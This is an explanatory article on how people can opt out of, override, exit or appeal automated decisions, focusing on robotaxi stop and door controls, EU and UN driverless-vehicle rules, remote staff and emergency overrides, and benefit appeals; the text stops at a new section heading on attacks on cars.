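# Overriding, opting out of and appealing automated decisions, from driverless cars to benefits and credit

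## The four powers a person can have over an automated decision

An automated decision is a choice affecting a person that a machine makes, or largely settles, without a human considering the case. For example, software may reject a loan application, stop a benefit payment, rank job candidates or steer a driverless taxi across a junction. A setting is high-risk if a wrong decision could cause someone to lose their life, health, liberty, income or home. In these settings, the person affected may have one or more of four powers over what the machine does.

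An opt-out is a person's refusal, before a decision, to have a machine make it. An override replaces the machine's action with a human's while the machine is acting. Exit also happens while the machine is acting, and here it means only physically leaving a vehicle, which requires that the vehicle is standing still and that a door opens. An appeal is a request, after the decision, that someone with the power to change it look at it again.

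All of these powers depend on something that somebody else has to supply. An opt-out is of little use without a human alternative, which means a person who can decide the case or perform the service instead. An override needs controls within reach. An appeal needs a reviewer with the authority to change the decision, and enough time for the change to help.

### The Blueprint of 2022

The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, published on 4 October 2022, set out five protections for people subject to automated systems. Under one of them, "Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback", people "should be able to opt out, where appropriate", and to reach a person who can quickly fix problems.

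A longer text, the White House's *Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback*, illustrates this with cases. Colorado, for instance, required applicants for unemployment benefits to verify their identity with a smartphone, and people without one had no readily available human alternative. The White House says an opt-out should come with short, clear notice, be convenient, and not leave anyone worse off for using it. People should also get timely human help when a system fails or when they want to contest a result. For time-critical systems, that help should come immediately or, where possible, before the harm occurs, as when a building manager opens the door because the card reader has broken. The systems listed as time-critical include voting, building access, health care and anything that can withhold wages. The list is open-ended but does not mention cars.

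For sentencing and medical care, the White House went further and wanted a human to consider the case before any high-risk decision took effect. This is human review, in which a person examines a machine's decision, and it can happen without an appeal.

The principle's weak point is the qualifier "where appropriate". Appropriateness was to depend on "reasonable expectations in a given context", with a focus on accessibility and on especially harmful impacts. But people's expectations depend on what they are used to. People who can still telephone a benefits office expect a person to answer. Ten years after the last phone line closes, an official could fairly say that nobody expects this any more, and the qualifier would then excuse the lack of a human alternative that the principle was meant to provide. The principle's text does not specify who decides what is appropriate. The full White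 House document also allowed that the principles might not apply, in whole or in part, in some settings, including police work.

The Hill reported at the launch that the Blueprint's proposals were nonbinding and had no enforcement mechanism, so companies could adopt or ignore them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 built on the Blueprint and gave federal agencies instructions. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term, according to the law firm Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025). The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order* describes the Blueprint itself as "likely no longer operative". Its text remains on an archive site, marked as historical material. Some states had by then passed protective laws of their own, including Colorado and Illinois, according to Bloomberg Government's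 *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset*.

### Requests that resemble an opt-out or an appeal

Opting out of an automated decision changes who or what decides, whereas withdrawing consent to data use limits what is done with a person's information. A person may stop a lender from selling her records or training software on them, but the same software may still score her next application. Conversely, an applicant who insists on a human decision-maker will usually have to let that human read her file.

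Explanations are easier to mistake for appeals, since people tend to want both at once. The Blueprint kept them separate. Its principle on notice and explanation, as reproduced in Digital Policy Alert's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, is about knowing how and why a system determined an outcome. In one of the White House cases, which first appeared in *Wired*, a hospital refused a patient pain medication because software had confused her medication history with her dog's. Even after she tracked down the explanation, she went without pain relief because the doctors were afraid to override the system.

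A complaint differs from an appeal because the person who reads it may have no power over the decision. The robotaxi company Waymo tells riders in *Feedback* that its team regularly reviews their comments and that Support takes complaints about the service. Complaints can bring an apology, a refund or later improvements to the car, but it is usually too late to change a driving decision. The White House expected much more from an appeal. If the human reviewer overrules the machine, the organisation should apply the new decision to every component of the system and reverse any effects the old one has already had.

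### Who is driving, and who else can act on the car

An occupant's chance of overriding an automated car by taking over the driving depends on what the car's makers expect of the occupant. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving while it is active. It watches the road, plans manoeuvres, steers, brakes and accelerates, but it does not pick the destination. SAE International, an association of engineers, wrote the usual reference, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), with the standards body ISO. It defines six levels of driving automation, and only the top three involve an ADS.

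| Level | Role of the person in the car | What happens when that person asks the system to disengage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Nothing to disengage |
| 1 and 2 | Driver, who supervises a system that helps with steering, speed or both | It disengages immediately |
| 3 | Fallback user, who need not supervise but must be ready to drive when the system asks | It disengages immediately |
| 4 and 5 | Passenger, with no part in the driving | It may delay, and disengages only after the car has reached a safe stopped state or a driver has taken over |

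*Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, gives a test for Levels 1 and 2: anyone the maker expects to pay attention is still driving. Unlike a Level 5 system, a Level 4 system works only under set conditions, such as in one part of a city or in fair weather. A robotaxi confined to a single city fits Level 4. SAE International calls its levels technical rather than legal, so they don't give anyone any rights.

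The last column of the table shows the difference between an override and a stop request. Up to Level 3, the machine gives up control when the human asks. UN Regulation No. 157, on cars that keep their lane automatically, also lets the driver override the system at any time, according to a summary on the legal research site Lexploria. A robotaxi passenger can only make a stop request, which is weaker because the vehicle chooses how and where to end the trip. In a Waymo, the rider taps "Pull over" and the car looks for a safe spot, according to Waymo's *In-car features*. Reaching for the wheel does not give the passenger control. A reporter who rode through Austin for PYMNTS's *A New Kind of Uber* wrote that the ride will stop if anyone touches the controls or tries to sit in the driver's seat.

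Level 4 automation does not rule out an override, and whether a car has one depends on its design. Some cars that can drive themselves for a whole trip keep a working steering wheel and pedals. For automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) includes tests to check that a person can override or deactivate the system from both inside and outside the car.

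Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable stop that a vehicle seeks when it cannot or should not continue. SAE International's definition includes stopping in the current lane of travel, as well as pulling out of traffic or returning to a depot. A car stopped in the middle lane of a motorway may therefore have reached its minimal risk condition, even though a passenger who opened the door there would be in serious danger. The first global rules on driverless systems, which UN News (2026) reported in June, use the term "mitigated risk condition", which is perhaps more accurate. They replace SAE's levels with two classes of feature, one that needs a fallback user and one that does not, according to a software vendor's summary, AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*. The version for countries that approve vehicles jointly, UN Regulation No. 185, is still pending. The United Nations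 (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

People outside the car can also intervene. In remote assistance, staff elsewhere give the vehicle information or advice while it keeps driving itself. In an example from SAE International, a car stops for an object apparently too large to drive over, and a remote assistant looks through its cameras, sees an empty bag, and tells the car to go on. In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers and brakes, and can overrule the automated driving system. This is a true override, but the company controls it, not the passenger. Staff may also come in person. Waymo has told riders that if a car cannot continue, a roadside team will reach them within minutes and drive them the rest of the way.

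A police officer who signals to a driverless car relies on its software to interpret the signal correctly, just as it must interpret a red light. SAE International considers an officer who announces over a loudspeaker that traffic should ignore a stop sign, and concludes that the officer is not driving the car remotely. The announcement is another feature of the road for the automated driving system to sense. Waymo likewise says its system is designed to recognise sirens and police lights and to pull over as appropriate.

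### A taxi ride and a refused benefit

Suppose a woman has to cross a city at night and her app offers a driverless taxi. She can opt out by booking a car with a human driver, as long as the city still has some. She can only opt out of the whole trip, not of individual driving decisions. A cyclist in the next lane can't opt out. Once the ride begins, the passenger can't override the car, but she can request a stop, and she can exit after the car has halted and a door has opened.

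Then the taxi changes lanes into the path of a van. They may collide three seconds after the taxi starts to move over. Nobody can appeal the lane change before it happens, and a reviewer can't reverse it afterwards. The woman can complain or claim for her injuries, and an investigator may establish that the software was at fault, but all of that concerns the consequences of the lane change.

Some months later, unable to work, she applies for a disability benefit, and software scores her forms and refuses her. In principle she could have opted out by asking at the outset for a caseworker to assess the claim. In 2022 the White House observed that paper and telephone processes generally remained in place where governments had automated access to benefits. But software may still decide a claim filed by telephone, and she would have to know that beforehand to ask for a person instead. She can't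 override the decision, because the scoring takes an instant and happens out of her sight. A caseworker who noticed the error before the letter went out could step in, but that power would be the agency's. She has no real way to exit either, because dropping the claim would leave her without the money, as the refusal did.

An appeal can work for someone who has been refused benefits, because a reviewer can still replace the decision a month later and the agency can pay what it owes from the original date. But the review cannot make up for the delay. The claimant's rent falls due while she waits, and she may already have lost her flat by the time an official corrects the error half a year later. The harm is worse when the system takes money away instead of declining to pay it. The White House cites a fraud-detection system for unemployment insurance that wrongly flagged people with slight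 discrepancies in their files. The authorities withheld their wages and seized their tax returns without giving them a chance to explain themselves to anyone.

Other decisions leave a few days for a person to correct a problem before they take effect. In at least 24 US states, according to the same White House text, voters can fix the problem and have their vote counted when software finds that the signature on their postal ballot does not match the one on file. This works because lawmakers put an interval between the software's finding and its effect. A car in moving traffic allows no such interval, so its passenger can only request a stop and get out.

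## Stopping a driverless vehicle and getting out

A robotaxi passenger who wants to get out has to find the control and press it. The car then has to choose a place to stop, brake and stay still, and a door has to open. Usually a support worker also comes on the line, and in Zoox's vehicles that person confirms the request before the car acts on it.

### From the request to the open door

Waymo riders can select "Pull over" in the phone app or on the car's screen, under cabin preferences. They can cancel the request, and Support may call in to check that everything is all right, except at the very end of a ride. In another version of the same help page, Waymo describes a "Pull over" button directly on the passenger screen. Finding the option under cabin preferences instead takes an extra tap or two, which might matter to a frightened rider who has never opened that menu.

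After a passenger presses the stop button, most of the wait is for the car to find a safe place to stop, because braking takes only seconds. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of driverless vehicles in the EU, a vehicle making this kind of stop should aim to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s². A car travelling at speed *v* with deceleration *a* stops in *v*/*a* seconds and *v*²/2*a* metres. At 4 m/s², it stops in about 3.5 seconds and 24 metres from 50 km/h, and in about 7 seconds and 96 metres from 100 km/h.

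Riders open a Waymo's door by pulling twice on the handle, a company spokesperson explained in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Woman and friends trapped in driverless car, TikTok video shows. Waymo responds*. According to Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), the Jaguar I-PACE, an electric car that Waymo adapted, will not drive itself while any door is open, and staff can unlock the doors remotely. Waymo's newer vehicle, the Ojai, which selected members of the public have begun riding in, has elevator-style doors (Quartz, 2026), so the double pull may not work on it.

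### The controls at Waymo, Tesla and Zoox

Tesla's Cybercab has two seats and no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox's robotaxi has two pairs of seats that face each other, and it can travel in either direction. The table compares both with Waymo's cars, using Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (September 2026) and Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025).

| | Waymo | Tesla Cybercab | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a rider asks for a stop | "Pull over" in the app or on the car's screen | "Pull Over" in the app or on the screen, or a physical STOP button between the ceiling lights | "Pull Over" on the screen, or a call button above the seats that reaches staff |
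| Where the vehicle stops | A safe spot of its choosing | The side of the road, or in its lane if the rider pulls the door lever all the way up | The earliest safe opportunity, once staff have confirmed the request |
| How a door opens | Two pulls on the handle | The screen or a light pull on the lever; a full pull works without power | The screen or staff; two emergency handles work by hand |

A passenger whose phone has died or whose screen has frozen can still press the Cybercab's STOP button. The button sends the same kind of request as the screen, and the car still pulls over to the side of the road, which may take longer on a highway.

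If a passenger pulls the Cybercab's door lever firmly and completely upwards during a ride, the door releases mechanically, and the car ends the trip and stops in its lane as soon as it safely can. At high speed, it may pull over instead of stopping at once. Of the controls in the table, the lever is the closest to an emergency stop. In the Model Y robotaxis that Tesla launched in June 2025, passengers had only "Pull Over" and "Support", while an employee in the front seat also had "Stop in Lane", according to Not Tesla App's *Tesla's New Camera Cleaning Feature and the Future of Cleaning Robotaxis*.

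Tesla's instructions for these controls are inconsistent. In its pages on doors, Tesla reserves the mechanical release for a car that has lost power, but in its emergency pages it tells riders to use the release if they are in imminent danger or the car has not pulled over when asked. It describes the STOP button as for emergencies only, but also lists it as a way to end a ride when there is no immediate danger. Tesla has good reason to discourage casual use, since a car that stops in a traffic lane can cause a collision. But a rider who only partly remembers the instructions could easily hesitate to use the control they need.

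When someone in a Zoox vehicle presses "Pull Over", a support worker speaks to the riders to confirm the request before the vehicle pulls over. This presumably prevents accidental stops, but it also makes stopping depend on a working connection and an available support worker. Zoox warns that a call may take a moment to connect. The emergency button on the ceiling connects to Zoox, not to 911, the American emergency number.

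Zoox's doors open only on the kerb side at roadside stops, and only when the vehicle has parked somewhere safe for getting out. If the screen does nothing and the passenger cannot reach staff, they can get out by pulling one of the two emergency handles while pushing the door. The handles are in diagonally opposite window wells.

After an unexpected stop, all three companies want riders to stay seated until support tells them otherwise. Their advice about collisions differs. Waymo has asked riders to stay belted in unless they urgently need to leave, while Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi* advises them to get out and move to a safe area if possible.

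### Doors that open without power

A door with an electric latch needs a second way to open in case the battery fails or a crash cuts the power. In the Cybercab, riders pull the same lever all the way. Tesla's *Cybercab rescue sheet* confirms that the doors open from inside with or without power, but the window can break if the power is out. Tesla advises riders to turn their heads away from the glass before pulling, and warns that the door, which swings outward and upward, may be heavy without power. Zoox (2025) tells emergency crews that a recorded announcement instructs people outside the vehicle to break the glass to the right of the doors, then pull the handle and the door together.

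In February 2026 China's industry ministry published a mandatory standard requiring new car models to have mechanical door releases both inside and outside from 1 January 2027. Models that already had approval get two more years. The American standard on door locks and latches, FMVSS No. 206, deals mainly with keeping doors shut in a crash, and at the start of 2026 it did not require a release that works without electricity. By then the US road safety agency, NHTSA, had opened an investigation into Tesla Model Y cars whose electric outside handles had failed, in some cases with children inside.

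A mechanical release only helps people who can find it and know how to use it. The owner of a private car has years to learn this, but a taxi passenger may ride in that vehicle only once.

### What European law requires

The EU regulation of 2022 lists what a driverless vehicle must offer its occupants before a manufacturer can sell it. The European Commission amended the regulation in March 2026, changing several definitions and adding an annex on automated valet parking. The passenger requirements, in Annex II, are unchanged in the consolidated text of 24 March 2026.

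Under point 6.3, occupants must have a means to request a minimal risk manoeuvre. The vehicle must then stop "in the safest possible place", taking account of traffic and the road, and signal its intention to the people inside and around it. In an emergency, automatic doors must unlock by themselves when it is safe. Passengers must also have a way out of a stationary vehicle, through the doors or an emergency exit. This duty has no safety condition, so they can leave even if the software classifies the location as unsafe.

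Points 6.2, 6.4 and 6.5 apply only if the manufacturer's safety plan relies on a "remote intervention operator", the regulation's name for a remote assistant. If it does, passengers must be able to call the operator through an audiovisual link marked with unmistakable signs. The operator must have cameras showing the cabin and the vehicle's surroundings, and must be able to open a powered door remotely.

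The wording leaves a lot to the designer, since a "means" to request a stop could be a large red button or a line in a submenu. The European Commission does not require a control that passengers can find by touch, and it sets no time limit for the vehicle to stop. Point 6.3 also does not mention loss of power, although an exit that stopped working when the battery failed would be hard to reconcile with the provision's purpose.

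Under point 10, a manufacturer may choose to provide manual driving at up to 6 km/h, a brisk walking pace, for maintenance or for taking over after a minimal risk manoeuvre. The person driving can walk alongside with a remote control if they stay within 10 metres and keep the vehicle in direct sight. Unless there is a fault, the system must keep watching for obstacles and help to stop the vehicle before it hits one. A vehicle that a person can drive faster than 6 km/h counts as "dual mode" and may switch between human and automated driving only at standstill. At 6 km/h a car covers 10 metres in six seconds, which is enough to clear a junction or a railway track, but the passenger has no right to move the car herself.

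These requirements affect few people for now. A manufacturer using the EU's scheme for driverless vehicles can register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type per year, although the European Commission has begun to lift this limit for valet parking. In California, companies draft their own rules for looking after passengers and submit them to the state's Public Utilities Commission for approval. In *Advice Letter 0004*, for example, Waymo asks the commission to approve a Passenger Safety Plan updated in January 2026, after the company won permission to use the Ojai vehicle and to serve more of the state.

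### Four trips that went wrong

Lake (2025), in *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control*, reported the account of Mike Johns, an artificial intelligence consultant whose Waymo began circling a car park on the way to Phoenix airport. The car went round eight times, and the problem took five to seven minutes to resolve. A support agent, speaking through the car's speakers, suggested a "routing issue" and said she could not control the car but was trying to pull it over. She also told him to use his app. "This problem is between you and the car, not my phone," he said afterwards. Waymo did not immediately answer Fortune's questions, but it told CNN that it had tried to reach him and left a voicemail.

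Johns seems not to have known, or not to have believed, that his phone was one of the car's controls. His irritation is understandable, since a passenger in trouble looks for a control in the car itself. The agent was apparently trying to make the car pull over from her end while it kept circling, so the same fault might have stopped "Pull over" from working on his phone. He told her he couldn't get out, which was true while the car was moving, even if the doors were unlocked.

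Waymo and a passenger, Becky Levin Navarro, gave conflicting accounts of a ride in Austin in April 2025. Navarro said the car drove past their destination, ignored her and her friends' pleas to be let out, and finally stopped in a "horrible spot" under an expressway bridge, where they sat for five minutes while other drivers honked. She said the car would not move, support refused to move it, and the doors unlocked only after she mentioned that they were filming for TikTok. Waymo replied that a rider had pressed "pull over" and that the car had stopped at the side of a road with a sidewalk. According to InsideEVs' *'Poor Dude': L.A. Man Spots Someone 'Trapped' Inside a Waymo*, the company added that the riders could have left safely at any time and that its staff never unlocked the door remotely.

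Both accounts of the door could be honest. Someone who pulls the handle once and finds the door still shut will conclude that it is locked, and may well stop pulling. If they pull again a few minutes later, during a call to support, and the door opens, it will look as if support opened it. On that reading, the passengers could have got out but did not know how. The stop request was a separate problem. If Waymo is right, the request worked, but the car selected a place that the company considered acceptable and the passengers considered dangerous, and they could not make it select another once it had stopped.

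Getting out was the obvious thing to do in only one of the four cases, which happened on light-rail tracks in Phoenix in January 2026. Video from the scene shows the passenger leaving a Waymo on the tracks and hurrying away. Pulling over could have done little to help, since a car stopped on the rails is still in the path of a train. The passenger could get out because the car was standing still. Someone else had to move the empty car off the tracks, and the European rules allow driving at walking pace for this sort of job.

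Elliot Slade was riding in a Waymo on Highway 101 in the San Francisco Bay Area in May 2026 when it came to a construction zone. According to ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), he said the car tried to merge into other lanes, then went through the cones and sped up. A highway patrol car chased it, and someone shouted "Stop Waymo". The Waymo left the zone and took an exit into a residential area. Slade said he and his fiancé feared for their lives. Waymo said it had identified improvements to make in construction zones and had voluntarily restricted freeway access while it made them. It also recalled the software of almost 4,000 cars. Records filed with the US road safety agency showed seven such cases on Bay Area roads in a single day that month.

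Slade did not tell ABC7 whether he had pressed "Pull over". If he had, the car would have needed to find a safe spot among cones and possibly workers, using the same software that had just misread the cones. A stop request relies on the system that the passenger no longer trusts, and it is least reliable when that system is wrong about where the car can safely go. A control that stopped the car in its lane would have relied less on the software, though stopping in a lane has its own dangers. Seven cases in a day suggest a fault in the fleet, which no passenger could have corrected from inside the car.

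None of the four trips went wrong because a button was missing. Johns apparently did not connect the app with the car, and Navarro's group may not have known about the second pull. In the construction zone, a request would probably not have helped when it mattered. But all four trips reached the news, and passengers who pressed "Pull over" and got out without trouble had nothing to post, so these cases cannot show how often the controls fail.

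### Passengers who cannot use a screen

Blind passengers have the most to gain from driverless cars, but touchscreens suit them badly. For *Designing for Dignity while Driving*, Ma, Gomez and colleagues (2025) took 16 blind and low-vision adults on 50-minute drives in a people carrier, in groups of up to three. A driver stood in for the automation and did not interact with them. The researchers asked the passengers to say aloud what they wanted to know, then continued the discussion in a laboratory.

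Participants repeatedly brought up doors. They wanted to be able to tell whether a door was locked and whether it would open in an emergency, and the video showed them exploring the doors by hand. One worried about having "an accident and the doors were locked" and being unable to find the release. Another thought automatic doors were dangerous because he might walk into one he expected to be closed. The Cybercab automatically opens a door as the rider's phone approaches. Tesla's system holds the door back when it detects an obstruction, which may stop the door from hitting someone but does not alert a blind person that the door is open.

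Participants most often preferred to use voice. They wanted to ask questions, such as why the car had just braked hard, and get answers on request without a constant commentary. To them, control meant having a say in decisions such as a detour more than operating the car. By that standard, the confirming call in a Zoox is closer to what they asked for than a silent button, although it would work poorly for a deaf passenger. According to Navarro, her group in Austin also tried saying "please let us out here", but the car drove on.

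The participants never rode in a driverless vehicle or had to stop one, so Ma and colleagues learned what blind passengers want and fear, but not how they manage with the controls now in use. Some of those controls should suit them better than a plain screen. Waymo's Ojai has braille markings and works with screen readers, and the Cybercab has a physical STOP button that a person can learn to find by touch. After an early stop, a blind rider faces another difficulty, because the car has chosen where to stop. Participants were already anxious about knowing where a car had dropped them off at an ordinary destination, and one described the inside of the car as a "safe bubble".

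Companies mostly deal with young children by not carrying them alone, or at all. Tesla does not allow anyone under 13 in Cybercab. In Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs*, the minimum age for riding alone is 18, except in the Phoenix and Nashville areas, where teenagers can have their own accounts from age 13. Zoox accepts children with a parent or guardian, who must make sure they wear seat belts. These rules assume that the accompanying adult stays well enough to act. If the adult fell ill, a small child probably could not reach a button on the ceiling, or pull a handle and push a door at the same time.

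Sleeping passengers are a more frequent problem. A taxi driver can shout at a sleeping passenger or shake him, but a robotaxi company can only speak through the loudspeakers and look through the cabin camera. *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls* (Carlson and Lung, 2026) describes Ditto Kasendar, who fell asleep in a Waymo in Los Angeles on a six-minute ride home from a party. A remote assistant tried repeatedly to wake him, then called 911. Nearly an hour after the trip had ended, firefighters opened the door and asked whether he was all right.

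The car had driven Kasendar to his destination without any problems and stopped, and he only had to get out. When a passenger does not answer, company protocols often require staff to call 911, because the passenger may be asleep or having a medical emergency and a camera may not show which. Crews then have to assume it is an emergency. Police and firefighters in Austin call these cases "sleepers", and a commander in the local ambulance service counted 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there, about 11 a month.

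## Taking control from the machine: occupants, remote staff and officials

Someone who takes the wheel and steers round an obstacle overrides the machine, whereas a passenger who taps "Pull over" only makes a request. A manufacturer can give the power to override to an occupant who can drive, a remote company employee, or a police officer or firefighter beside the car, without giving it to the others.

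### Occupants who can drive

The UN forum that writes vehicle rules adopted two closely related sets of global rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 is the version for joint approval, while Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries like the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The UN regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some small light vehicles, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on the rule-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs.

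Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough. An official approving a car may therefore spend more time judging how well the manufacturer has justified its handover design than timing a handover on a test track.

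The rules call a feature that needs a fallback user ADSF-1, and one that does not ADSF-2. AUTOCRYPT notes that an ADSF-1 system must verify that the fallback user is ready before it hands over control. With ADSF-2, a person who can drive may still be on board. SAE International made this point in a comment on the draft guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises. The owner of a private car could sit behind a working steering wheel with no duty to do anything, and then decide to drive.

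The rules are less clear than they should be about whether the car must let her take over. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, filed several change requests for a meeting in Sydney in October 2026. In one of them, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), they warn that a reader could take the present wording to mean that the system must begin handing over whenever the user asks. Under their amendment, an ADSF-2 system would begin handing over only if it could assess the user as available to take the driver's role, by the standard that applies to fallback users. They also want the rules to make clear that the system must respond to a request, which under the two proposals could mean refusing it.

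If a cabin camera failed or a user's face were hidden from it, the system might be unable to assess whether she was available. Under the amendment, the car would then keep driving, however alert she was.

The rules call the handover a "deactivation procedure", and the other change requests set out its steps. Suppose a man is watching a film on the car's screen while an ADSF-2 feature drives him along a motorway, and he asks to drive the last stretch. Under the proposals, the car first checks that he is available. When the procedure starts, the film stops, because the car provides it and allows it only while the system is driving. His music can keep playing. A film on his own phone can also keep playing, which seems a large gap, because the proposal covers only activities that the vehicle provides or enables.

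A visual signal, with a sound or a vibration, continues until the handover is finished or the system cancels it. The car must also establish that the driver is "suitably engaged". Under the adopted text, this depends partly on whether he is touching the steering wheel. The group would replace that criterion with whether he is in a physical position to operate the controls, and would also require him to have responded appropriately to the handover. It would let him look at several areas relevant to driving, rather than the single area in the present text, because a driver should not fail the test for checking a mirror before taking over.

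As he begins to steer, the system gradually reduces its control, but it may increase that control again if the car starts to respond unsafely. If he has not engaged by the time the transition should be over, the system ends the procedure. Because he started the handover, the car may go back to driving as before, but it must promptly notify him and give the reason.

Once the system starts the handover procedure, its warnings must grow stronger or more frequent if the user does not react in the expected time. They must include a vibration or other touch signal if the user has to respond at once. If the user still fails to engage, the system cannot go back to driving as before and must bring the car to a stable stop, called the mitigated risk condition. A notice telling a fallback user to prepare for a later handover would not start the procedure. The group also wants an ADSF-1 system to stop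 the car when there is too little time for a safe handover.

These proposals give the occupant less power than SAE International's Level 3, where the system disengages immediately on request. The argument for this is that a car at 110 km/h covers about 30 metres a second, and a man who has just woken up and grabbed the wheel may steer it into the next lane. The objection is that an occupant is most likely to want control urgently when she has seen something the system missed. If a ladder is lying 60 metres ahead, she has about two seconds to act. The system may correctly assess that she is not ready to drive even as the car is about to hit the ladder.

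A possible answer is to let an occupant brake even when the system refuses to hand over the steering. A person who is unfit to drive for the next ten minutes may still be right that the car should slow down now. A needless stop on a motorway endangers the people behind, but an occupant can judge the need to slow down faster than she can prepare to drive.

The proposed test would be decisive for robotaxis. A Cybercab has no driving controls, so no occupant could be in a physical position to operate them.

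The change requests are still proposals. A new UN working group holds its first meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments. It decides by consensus, so a single government could hold up any amendment. A guidance document on how to interpret the rules may come sooner. The forum could adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

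### Staff at a distance

"Remote operator" can mean someone who watches a map of the fleet or someone who steers a car from a desk. In a paper for the Sydney meeting, the United Kingdom sorted the terms for remote support into four categories. The first two columns of the table follow GlobalAutoRegs's summary, and the last applies the strict definition of an override.

| Kind of support | What the staff do | Is it an override? |
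|---|---|---|
| Remote termination | Disable automated driving features until they rescind the order | No. It ends the machine's driving, but no human drives in its place |
| Remote fleet management | Observe the vehicles without driving them | No |
| Remote assistance | Provide information while the system goes on driving | No. The system still decides how to move |
| Remote driving | Drive the vehicle | Yes |

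Remote termination may be the most powerful of these for the company, because it can take a faulty feature out of use across many cars, which no passenger could do. For a passenger on board, it works like a stop request made by somebody else. Another British paper for the same meeting lists it, alongside faults and collisions, among the reasons a car may go to a mitigated risk condition.

The line between assistance and driving is harder to draw, because an assistant can do more than supply facts. An assistant may give the system revised tactical goals, according to Newly Possible's *Automated Driving Roles*, a reference table of terms from different legal systems. Tactical decisions include whether to change lanes or go round an obstacle. An assistant might tell a car to pass a parked lorry, and the software would then choose when to go, steer, and brake if needed, which can prevent a collision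 with a cyclist the assistant has overlooked. But if the software wrongly classifies a drifting plastic sheet as a wall, the assistant may be unable to make the car go through it. A practical test is whose decision prevails when the human and the software disagree, which in remote driving should be the human's.

Waymo's remote staff help riders in ways such as unlocking a door or trying to get a car to pull over, but this help does not include driving. The clearest override at Waymo comes from the roadside team, which is slow to arrive but puts a person with a full view of the street behind the wheel.

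Staff may also control whether a stopped car can set off again. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a paper on how vehicles leave the minimal risk condition, cites an international standard, ISO 23793-1, under which resuming operation afterwards always requires "human interaction with the system". In a robotaxi that human will usually be an employee. The requirement is sensible, since a car that stopped because of a fault should not set off again merely because the fault signal has disappeared. But it also means that a passenger who wants to leave a dangerous place may have to wait for someone to approve the departure.

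Staff with full remote driving could rescue cars in trouble, but only while the radio link works. A company is most likely to want a human driver in places the software was not designed for, such as a flooded street or an unmapped building site. SAE International's standard requires an automated driving system to perform a fallback when it leaves its operational design domain, the set of conditions it was built for. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) explains that the standard does not directly address a remote person who drives the car on from there. If the link then fails, the car has to stop itself, possibly using the same system that is already outside its conditions.

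Losing the link is less of a problem with remote assistance than with remote driving, because the software is already driving the car. But a car that is waiting for advice still won't receive it. The United Kingdom has suggested that the UN group might develop requirements for how a system performs when expected remote support does not arrive. At present, the British plan starts with agreed categories and definitions, and an amendment that adds no new requirements.

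### Police and firefighters

An official beside the road usually wants a car to do something specific, such as reverse out of a street or drive over a kerb to let an ambulance through. A shout and a wave are enough to direct a human driver. Under the draft guidance to the UN rules, a system must have strategies to detect and respond to instructions from "road-safety agents" (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A car with a fallback user can respond by handing over to that person. A further proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would also accept switching off the automated driving system so that something else can comply.

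A robotaxi has no fallback user. If its software cannot interpret a firefighter's gesture, the firefighter needs either a staff member who can get the car to move or a way to move it herself.

California's 2026 rules give emergency officials access to a vehicle's manual override and require companies to answer officials' calls within 30 seconds. A company must also direct its fleet out of an emergency zone within two minutes. The rules also let police issue notices of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks traffic law.

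Only the manual override lets an official control the vehicle herself. It works best in a vehicle with a steering wheel, such as a converted Jaguar, which a firefighter can drive much as she would any other car. If a vehicle has no wheel, the manufacturer has to supply another control, and the crew has to know about it before the fire. This could be a remote control that moves the vehicle at walking pace, which European law permits. Crews in a city with three robotaxi companies may have to learn three procedures, and may need each one only once a year.

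Access also has to be easy for a firefighter in a hurry but hard for a thief. Emergency staff can use an override to move a passenger away from a fire, but an officer can also use it to hold her in place for questioning, and she has no obvious way to check that the person using it is an officer.

The 30-second limit covers how soon somebody answers, but doesn't guarantee that the car will move soon. If the person on the line can only advise the software, the official reaches the same remote assistance as before, only faster. That is still useful, because a firefighter dragging a hose towards a stationary taxi cannot wait in a queue, and a person immediately understands "reverse ten metres".

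A car travelling at 40 km/h covers 1.3 kilometres in two minutes, so a taxi that was a kilometre from a burning building when the message went out could reach it before the company's deadline. The instruction to the fleet keeps later cars away, but for the first few to arrive, officials still need signals the software can recognise or a control they can reach.

No equivalent federal duties are in preparation. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, is updating its guidance on automated driving, which may include chapters on emergency responders and remote assistance, but the guidance is voluntary. The agency opened the subject for comment on 31 July 2026 and plans to accept comments for a year.

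Before giving a car any instruction, an officer has to know whether anyone is driving it. Japan has proposed marker lamps at the front and rear that stay lit while the system drives, partly to help with traffic enforcement. In surveys in Japan, Britain, the United States and Germany, about 70% of respondents supported a way for people outside a car to tell whether it is driving itself. The lamps would also show this to everyone else, including anyone who wants to stop the car and expects it not to drive at them.

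### When someone attacks the car

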